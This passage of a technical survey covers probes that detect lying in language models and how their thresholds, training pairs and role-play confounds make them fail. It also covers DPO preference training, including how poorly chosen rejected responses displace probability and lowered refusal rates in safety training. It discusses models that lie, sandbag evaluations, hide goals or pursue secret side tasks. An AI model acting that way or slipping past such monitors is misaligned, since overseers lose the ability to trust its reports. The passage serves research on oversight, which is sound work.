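Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, offer a way to check whether a set of pairs isolates a single feature. They replace the loss with a calculation that has an exact solution. In its simplest form, it looks for the direction *v*, of length 1, that makes

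Σ (*v* · *x*⁺)(*v* · *x*⁻)

as negative as possible, where *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ now stand for the centered activations and the sum runs over all pairs. A pair that scores 3 and −3 along a direction contributes −9. A pair that scores 3 and 3, because the direction represents something the two texts share, contributes 9. Scores of 0.1 and −0.1 are also opposite but contribute only −0.01, so a direction along which hardly anything varies can't win by accident.

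The calculation also returns the other directions, ranked, with a number for how strongly the two members of each pair differ along each direction. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first number should be much larger than the rest, and for some datasets it was. For COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two numbers were much larger than the rest, and the first direction tracked how pleasant the answers were. After "The host served dinner to his guests," for example, the two options are that the guests went hungry and that they were gracious. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time. Over 30 runs on the same data, contrast-consistent search had a median accuracy of 55% and never exceeded 68%.

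### The same sentence under two instructions

Contrast-consistent search keeps the question fixed and changes the answer, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs with the same reply but different instructions. Later researchers call these instruction-pair probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and supply the same reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." They drop the last five tokens, so the probe uses the activations for "The blue whale is the…", before the sentence has become true or false. The probe learns to classify which instruction the model received.

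Because the reply is identical in both members of a pair, a detector can't use its wording to tell them apart. The pair differs only in the instruction and everything it changes in the model. That difference could be an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues interpret it, but it could also be the character the model is playing or whether the reply follows the instruction.

Early probes reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting when a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on an evaluation, but they have done worse on later tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B separated the true answers from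 the false ones with an AUC of 0.862. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the ordinary prompt, so the probe could have separated them by recognizing the prompt alone. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the character prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

Researchers suspected that a lie-detection probe was partly detecting obedience. To check, they asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction. The AUC was 0.170, meaning that the probe usually rated the incorrect sum as more truthful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar test that many lie-detection probes also fail, in which a model told to be dishonest makes both true and false statements.

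Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so it could not both obey and tell the truth. When both answers in a pair followed the character prompt, this probe had an AUC of 0.976. It also scored a perfect 1 on the bracket test, which is less surprising because its training data was designed to separate truth from obedience. Other confounds probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, another lie detector scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 on the characters.

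*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can push a probe's AUC far below 0.5, a result that could be mistaken for evidence that the model is hiding what it knows. In the paper's game, a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same. When the probe is tested on conversations with rivals, where the two are always opposite, it scores worse as a truth detector the more closely it follows the expected answer.

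For a version of Gemma 2 that had learned to deceive every rival, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the prompt, which states the secret bit.

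### Which innocent responses set the alarm

A probe gives each response a score, and the threshold for flagging a response is usually set by running the probe on a set of innocent responses and choosing the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. These responses are a different comparison alternative from the honest examples used in training. The probe learns which direction to measure from the training examples, and the threshold set with the innocent responses determines how far along that direction a response must be to get flagged for review.

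A lie detector's threshold can be set using ordinary chat. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) set the threshold for an instruction-pair probe so that it flagged 1% of responses to a standard collection of everyday requests, then tested the probe on models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender that the model relies on but denies having. The AUC was 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it let through, was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The threshold from everyday chat was probably wrong for these conversations.

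Cooney and colleagues also found that the code released with the original instruction-pair probe set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the described method first averages the scores over each response. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe and the lies were the same.

The other option is to use honest replies from the situation being monitored. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) does this, counting false alarms on truthful responses held out from the same data that the model trains on. The resulting rate better predicts false alarms in that situation, but honest replies must be collected there first, and the rate may be wrong in other situations.

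A strict limit on false alarms can make a good probe look poor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for one kind of deception by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The AUC reflects the whole range of scores, while the threshold for a 1% limit depends entirely on the few neutral turns that happen to score highest.

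### Fiction and role-play

Instruction-pair probes often raise false alarms on fiction. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default version flagged many harmless pieces of creative writing. They cite Levy's earlier conclusion that probes of this type mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. This is roughly what we would expect from the two alternatives. The training pairs contain only factual statements, so they give the probe no examples of stories that count as honest. The threshold is set to limit false alarms on everyday chat, which doesn't guarantee a low rate on stories.

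Suppose one conversation in five is a request for fiction and the probe flags 30% of those. Fiction alone would cause false alarms in 6% of all conversations, though the developers aimed for 1%. They could add stories to the set that determines the threshold. This would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would also miss more lies, because the threshold would rise for all conversations. Adding stories to the training data as honest examples might work better, since that could change what the probe measures.

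Role-play causes similar errors. In one test, the system prompt instructed the model to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on a different pair of instructions, one to state the truth exactly and the other to state the opposite, correctly scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react to a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie, which fits von Klinski and colleagues' finding about obedience.

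Researchers don't all agree on what counts as a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a flat-earther character as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. Natarajan and colleagues think AI companies would rather not have benign role-play flagged. A developer has to settle this before choosing the innocent examples, since the same answer could count as innocent or deceptive.

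### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of instruction pair affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements used as replies, the layer and the tokens they read activations from. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained, and did the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

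| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The second model, which is much larger and comes from another company, gave nearly the same result, which is reassuring. The percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma, for example, they compared only three layers, and a very early layer might have done much worse and raised the share attributed to layer choice. Even so, anyone building such a probe would do well to spend more time on the instructions than on the facts.

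The researchers next asked whether different kinds of deception need different instructions. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. The pair for concealment tells the model either to be open about the basis for its claims or to hide how it knows things. They also wrote pairs that only reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They then tested all the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses by Gemma.

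The default pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The researchers used separate validation examples to choose the best single pair, which reached 0.721. Choosing whichever of the 16 specialized pairs did best on each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the gains were very uneven.

| Dataset | Default pair | Best specialized pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false answer | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
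| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Natarajan and colleagues got the figure of 0.797 by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, the best one on any dataset would look better than average by luck, particularly on a small dataset, and one of the ten datasets has only 54 responses. They acknowledge that 0.797 is a ceiling, and an overseer who has to choose a pair before seeing any lies shouldn't expect to reach it.

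In the first of two checks, each dataset was split in half at random, and the probe that did best on one half was ranked on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so the winners were not just lucky. But choosing a probe this way still requires labeled lies of the right kind, and ranks don't show how much of the gain in AUC would hold on the other half.

The second check is closer to what an overseer would face. The researchers generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested how well the probe written for that kind did on it. The matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with the two or three expected from random ordering, and it beat the default probe in 12. They conclude that the ceiling is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance, which seems too strong when the matching probe ranked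 near the top only half the time. Much like the training data, the test data came from instructions to deceive in a particular way, whereas a model that lies for its own reasons won't have been told which kind of lie to tell.

The 16 probes also overlap considerably. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were so closely correlated that the probes were probably measuring much the same thing. On several of the generated datasets, many probes did well, not just the intended one.

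### Several detectors or one

Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, write instruction pairs for those, and test the probes on matching scenarios. This is sensible for a company with one clear concern, such as a model concealing what it can do, and writing another pair takes very little work. The advice is less useful for catching deception that nobody has thought of yet.

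They also suggest combining several specialized probes, which would cover more kinds of deception but also raise more false alarms. Sixteen independent probes that each flagged 1% of innocent responses would together flag about 15% of them. Real probes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but more overlap also means less benefit from using sixteen.

Another option is to train one probe on many kinds of pair. Cooney and colleagues tried this with the varied pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, on 31 models that they prompted to lie for many different reasons. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair. Accuracy rose on some models and fell on others (Qwen 3.6 27B went from 0.84 to 0.92, and Qwen 3.5 27B from 0.95 to 0.82). This suggests that variety alone isn't enough for a general detector. It doesn't contradict the advice to match probes to threats,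 since this method pools the pairs instead of matching them.

The best evidence for a general detector comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. In about three quarters of these, the model answers honestly or deceptively and then replies to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" These transcripts include every combination of honest and deceptive answers and replies, and they are labeled by whether the final reply is a lie.

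| First answer | Final reply is "Yes" | Final reply is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | honest | lie |
| Deceptive | lie | honest |

In these transcripts, the word "Yes" and a deceptive first answer each appear equally often with lies and with honest replies, so a probe can't do well by detecting only one of them. It has to respond to the combination. Balancing the transcripts this way is the same remedy as collecting all four combinations of harm and refusal.

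Hollinsworth and colleagues often apply the probes by adding a question about truthfulness to the end of the conversation, scoring it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No," and subtracting one score from the other. Like Burns and colleagues, they compare two answers to the same question. If fiction or an odd topic raises both scores equally, the subtraction removes that effect.

On a test in which AI agents secretly pursue a second task, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. Because the honest alternative used the same words as the lie, no monitor could tell them apart by reading the text. The probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

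These probes use far more data than the earlier ones, and the most powerful also read many layers and tokens together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the better alternatives. They are meant to detect only statements the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths, and most of the training conversations are artificial. The general detector also needed some matching. On a second set of agent tasks with long transcripts, broad questions about whether the agent had done anything unwanted produced too many false alarms. The researchers had to ask instead whether it had worked toward a hidden side task, which an overseer could do only if they already suspected one.

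## Chosen and rejected responses in preference training

In preference training, the comparison alternative is the rejected response in each pair. A poorly chosen rejected response changes how the model behaves, so it can do more damage than a bad contrast pair in lie detection, which only produces a misleading probe.

### What a preference reveals

Most preference training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (Evaluators also use it to rank whole language models.) Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and people prefer the chosen response *y*⁺ to the rejected response *y*⁻ with probability

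*P*(*y*⁺ over *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If the rewards are 2 and 0, people prefer the first response 88% of the time. If they are 102 and 100, the answer is still 88%, because the formula contains only the difference.

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) shows that even ideal training recovers the quality of responses only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Someone who picks the less bad of two terrible answers can produce the same data as someone who picks the better of two excellent ones.

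Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The developer wants a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference model π_ref, which is the model before this training. A number β sets how strongly to penalize movement. The best policy is then

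π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π*(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss that DPO makes small:

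*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The cancellation makes DPO cheap, but it also removes the only term that involved the responses outside the pair.

### Options the chooser never considered

A choice is evidence about what someone values only in relation to the options they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a learner is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

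The standard formula for a choice from a set *C* is, in its simplest form,

*P*(*c*) = exp(*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*r*(*c*′))

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between two theories, that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by 2 units of reward or the plain one by 2 units. If it assumes a choice between both packets, the purchase has a probability of 0.88 under the first theory and 0.12 under the second, so the robot becomes 88% confident in the first. If it knew that the shopper had seen only one packet, the purchase would be certain under either theory, and the robot would remain undecided.

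Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal and a robot infers how much the person minds crossing lava. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of error. The worst cases arose when the set of options the robot assumed the person had left out some real ones and included better ones that the person didn't have. For example, a person with two bad routes might pick the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's assumed set is shorter and safer, the robot wrongly concludes that the person likes long routes and lava. The average loss for this type of error was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the assumed set also included all of the person's real options. The researchers suggest erring toward a larger assumed set.

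This error is easy to avoid with preference pairs because the data includes both options, but someone who looks only at the chosen responses can still make it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 chosen responses are refusals, and in 850 of those cases the rejected response was also a refusal. A developer who overlooks the rejected responses might conclude that the graders strongly favor refusing, even though the graders had no other option in those 850 cases.

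### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the chosen response itself becomes less likely.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome A | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Outcome B | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. A developer would presumably prefer outcome A, because in outcome B the model usually gives a response that nobody compared with any other.

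Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained three small models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt and one preference pair.

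When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never," the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Gemma-2B also shifted toward "yes" and "Yeah," though less sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No," the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to the same word with different spacing or capitals. These are the largest drops at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts, so they don't show the typical effect.

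A one-dimensional example shows how training can make "Yes" more likely through a comparison that doesn't include it. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a stored vector for that word. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with "No" at −1, "Never" at −2 and "Yes" at +1, and the state starts at 0, so all three words are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = +1. After a step of one unit, the scores for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are −1, −2 and +1. Each word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so "Yes" is now the most likely of the three.

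| Word | Before | After preferring "No" to "Never" | After preferring "No" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (−1) | 33% | 11% | 26% |
| Never (−2) | 33% | 4% | 71% |
| Yes (+1) | 33% | 84% | 4% |

The model now says "No" 2.7 times as often as "Never", as intended, but it says "Yes" 84% of the time. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes the negative meaning they share and leaves the difference, which is that "No" is less negative, and "Yes" is further in that direction.

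In the last column, the chosen word is the same but the rejected word is "Yes," so the state moves one unit in the opposite direction. "No" still becomes less likely, but the probability now goes to "Never," which would be a fairly harmless substitute.

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, so the effect may be less extreme. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-word responses, the chosen word loses more probability, or gains less, the more its vector aligns with the rejected word's. The same happens when the vectors of other likely words align with the difference between the chosen and rejected words' vectors.

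### Refusals compared with refusals

The same problem can make safety training backfire. Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer. If both were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose between them.

The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

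To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a similarity score from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. For each response, they add up the model's internal vectors just before it produces each word. If *a* is the sum for the chosen response and *b* the sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = *a* · *b* − *a* · *a*

A higher score means the model represents the responses more similarly. For example, if *a* = (2, 1) and *b* = (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If *b* = (−1, 2) instead, the score is 0 − 5 = −5.

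The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, each group with different CHES scores. Groups with higher scores always produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign. A model can represent two responses almost identically even when they share few words.

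The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so for the refusal data Razin and colleagues adjusted it for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did.

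Pairs with one refusal and one answer tended to have low scores, so a developer might get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs. This wouldn't work for training unrelated to refusals, where nobody has such convenient labels. Filtering also discards pairs of refusals, which may be the developer's only evidence about which refusals are polite and which are insulting.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

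Another approach is to keep the pairs and change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes displacement to the outsized influence of the rejected response. The loss contains the logarithm of the rejected response's probability, and this logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already unlikely rejected response even less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one.

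Their bounded version replaces the rejected response's probability under the new model with a mixture:

π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the rejected response's original probability, which limits what training can gain by suppressing that response. With λ = 0.5, the mixture in outcome B above is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The chosen response, at 20%, is 1.14 times as likely as that, down from 1.33 times before training, so outcome B now counts as worse than no training. In outcome A the ratio rises to 2.67. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss never increases, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half in this example. The proof covers one pair per prompt.

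On an instruction-following test, a very small Qwen model scored 27.2 when trained with the bounded loss and 25.3 with DPO. A larger Qwen model scored 74.3 with the bounded loss and 72.7 with DPO. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the guarantee is better supported than the improvement in scores.

Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses changes. Leaving out their adjustment for length, the penalty is proportional to

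(log[(π(*y*⁺) + π(*y*⁻)) / (π_ref(*y*⁺) + π_ref(*y*⁻))])²

In the example, the pair of responses starts with 70% of the probability. Outcome A raises this to 75% and incurs a penalty of 0.005, while outcome B lowers it to 25% and incurs a penalty of 1.06. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the change improved scores in relative terms by more than 20% on a chat benchmark and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

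They also explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely. For most words, the logarithm of the probability changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in a response was typically around 10, which makes that word about 22,000 times less likely. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so one such drop is enough to make the whole response very unlikely, even if the model would still write most of the rest.

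Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute displacement to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a version of the training problem that applies this penalty only to responses in the dataset. If *t* is a response's new probability divided by its old one, DPO's penalty is proportional to *t* log *t*, which is lowest at *t* = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the optimal solutions to this version, responses in the dataset keep at most 37% of their original probability, provided some response outside it has at least as high a reward. They instead use (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest at *t* = 1, where the probability is unchanged. When they trained a Llama model to summarize posts, this penalty reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO. *ACPO* (2026) addresses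 the same problem in models that handle images as well as text.

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) doubt that displacement is always a fault. Learning to follow varied instructions may require a model to spread its probability over many good responses, which would make the original favorites less likely. They compared DPO with a variant designed to make chosen responses more likely. The variant did better than DPO on eight question-answering tests but worse than every DPO run on WildBench, a test of general instructions. It also did worse than most DPO runs on Arena-Hard, another such test.

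Won and colleagues describe what Razin and colleagues would call benign displacement, so the findings are compatible. An overseer can't tell from the chosen response's probability alone whether displacement is benign. The refusal experiment tested this by sending the model unsafe requests and counting the refusals.

### How good the rejected response should be

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much the chosen and rejected responses each contribute. They sorted responses into five levels of quality and trained a Llama 3.1 model on different combinations. The table gives its scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a strong baseline's and the score is corrected for length. The model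 scored 12.7 before this training.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. The second comparison is confounded because a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two. The researchers therefore kept the chosen responses the same in training and varied how close the rejected ones were in quality. The wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. They conclude that the quality of the rejected response matters little compared with that of the chosen one.

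This is compatible with Cho and colleagues' claim that the rejected response dominates the loss. Their claim is about what happens to the rejected response's probability during training, whereas Pan and colleagues address which response a developer should pick. Training could push down the probability of whatever response is in the rejected position too hard, regardless of its quality.

Pan and colleagues also derive a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l:

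π_DPO ∝ π_ref × (π_w/π_l)^(1/β)

The rejected responses have as much weight in this formula as the chosen ones. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the user who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix a curt refusal, a polite refusal or a full answer. Polite refusals make up 80% of the chosen responses, and the other two types make up 10% each. With β = 1, the formula gives one result if 80% of the rejected responses are curt refusals and another if 80% are full answers, with the remaining two types at 10% each in both cases.

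| Response after training | Rejected mostly curt refusals | Rejected mostly full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 1% | 11% |
| Polite refusal | 88% | 88% |
| Full answer | 11% | 1% |

Users would get a full answer eight times as often in the first case, but a test that counted only polite refusals would show no effect from the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues used benchmarks of general ability, so their results don't show that the choice of rejected response is unimportant for behavior like refusal.

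Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, argue that training suffers when the rejected response is too bad. They drew 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and picked seven by reward: the highest, the lowest, the average, and those one and two standard deviations from the average on either side. They ran DPO on all 21 possible pairings. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the average. When it was paired with a response two standard deviations above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than with the usual pairing of highest and lowest. The usual pairing had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model was overfitting to differences that were too easy to learn.

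The two-standard-deviation figure is probably less exact than it sounds. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend substituting the worst of five random responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below. Both versions of the advice support avoiding the extreme tail.

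Pan and colleagues never tested that tail, because their worst response was the worst of five, so their finding that it made the best rejected response fits the sweet-spot study quite well. The two studies' results seem to conflict on rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen one. Using such responses lowered Pan and colleagues' score by about 3 points. When Xiao and colleagues paired chosen responses two standard deviations above the average with rejected responses one above, the score fell to 34.6%, more than 13 points below their best. This is possibly because Xiao and colleagues drew both responses from the same model, whereas Pan and colleagues combined several sources, so their "best" and "high" responses may have differed more. Pan and colleagues say that DPO learns little when the two distributions are almost the same.

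Won and colleagues propose that developers choose a whole distribution of rejected responses rather than a level of quality. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the developer wants to reach a target policy π*, the rejected ones should come from

π_l ∝ π_ref × (π_ref/π*)^β

Suppose a model gives curt refusals 50% of the time, partial answers 30% and full answers 20%, and the developer wants 20%, 30% and 50% respectively. With β = 1, the rejected responses should be 77% curt refusals, 18% partial answers and 5% full answers. Responses that the model gives too often are even more common in the rejected set than in the model's own output.

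This agrees mathematically with Pan and colleagues, because putting the ideal distribution into their formula gives exactly the target policy. In practice, a developer would have to know the target probabilities in advance, and someone who knew them for every response would have little need for preference data. Won and colleagues confirmed the result in an artificial setting where they had chosen the target themselves.

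Pan and colleagues also state that a training step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if it never appears in the preference data, which does conflict with the work on displacement. In the toy case, "Yes" never appears in the data, yet its probability rises from 33% to 84%. Their result would be roughly right if training could adjust each response separately. Raising the score of "No" by 1 and lowering that of "Never" by 1, while keeping the score of "Yes" the same, would raise the probability of "No" to 67% and lower that of "Yes" only from 33% to 24%. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on two of them also affects the others.

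### How similar the two responses should be

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that are sufficiently distinct, but very distinct pairs tend to have confounds. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) recommend pairs that differ greatly in quality and little in anything else. They measure this with the ratio

DCRM = (σ(Δ*r*) − 0.5) / (*e* + *p* + 1)

where Δ*r* is the difference in reward, *e* the number of word-level edits between the responses, and *p* the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model.

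In their clearest example of a bad arrangement, the chosen response always comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Training on such pairs lowered a small Llama 3.2 model's AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 10.3. The stronger model used more emojis, among other habits, and the trained models picked up its style. When both responses came from the same model, the score rose to between 19.4 and 24.6. Across many datasets, the ratio correlated with improvement at 0.59, somewhat more strongly than any of its parts did. Developers can also limit the differences by rewriting a rejected response to add a single unwanted feature, as some do to correct a biased reward model.

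For refusals, this advice could recreate the problem that Razin and colleagues found. Suppose two short refusals differ by 0.02 in reward, 20 edits and 5 units of log probability. Their DCRM is about 0.0002, compared with 0.00005 for a refusal and a full answer that differ by 0.1 in reward, 400 edits and 100 units of log probability. Choosing pairs by this ratio would favor the two refusals. Huang and Goyal tested general conversation, where displacement may often be benign, so a developer working on safety shouldn't rely on their measure alone.

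Mohsin and colleagues limited the differences between chosen and rejected responses by splitting training into two stages. They had models solve mathematics problems using eight strategies, such as working backward from the answer. Comparing a well-executed bad strategy with a badly executed good one would give the model a confusing signal. The first stage therefore compared the best strategy for each problem with each of the other seven, and the second compared better and worse attempts at the same strategy. The share of problems on which models picked the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%.

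About a quarter of the pairs in the second stage are deliberately close in quality, so that the model learns fine distinctions. Two other papers argue for keeping difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) challenges the practice of filtering them out and introduces them through a curriculum. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair too similar for DPO may still contain useful local information if training treats it as a comparison rather than trying to widen the gap between its responses.

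This is compatible with the finding that such pairs cause displacement under ordinary DPO, because the proposals change how training uses the pairs. But it conflicts with the idea that filtering is the best remedy. The curriculum method outperformed two existing remedies for displacement on general preference data, though that doesn't show it would be safe to train a model on thousands of pairs of refusals.

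## Reference models in comparative judging

A preference pair compares two responses, but developers also want to know which of several language models is best overall. They compare the models' answers to the same prompts, so the comparison alternative is another model. The judge is usually a language model too, because human judges are slow and expensive. It reads a prompt with one or two responses, then gives a score or picks a winner.

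A developer can have a judge evaluate models in several ways. With absolute scoring, the judge sees one response at a time and rates it, for example from 1 to 7. In an all-pairs comparison, the judge compares every model with every other model on every prompt. An anchored comparison requires fewer judgments because the judge compares all the other models with a single reference model, called the anchor. (The anchor is unrelated to the reference model in DPO.) The table gives the number of judgments for *M* models and *N* prompts.

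| Method | Judgments | With 22 models and 750 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | *N* × *M* | 16,500 |
| All pairs | *N* × *M*(*M* − 1)/2 | 173,250 |
| One anchor | *N* × (*M* − 1) | 15,750 |

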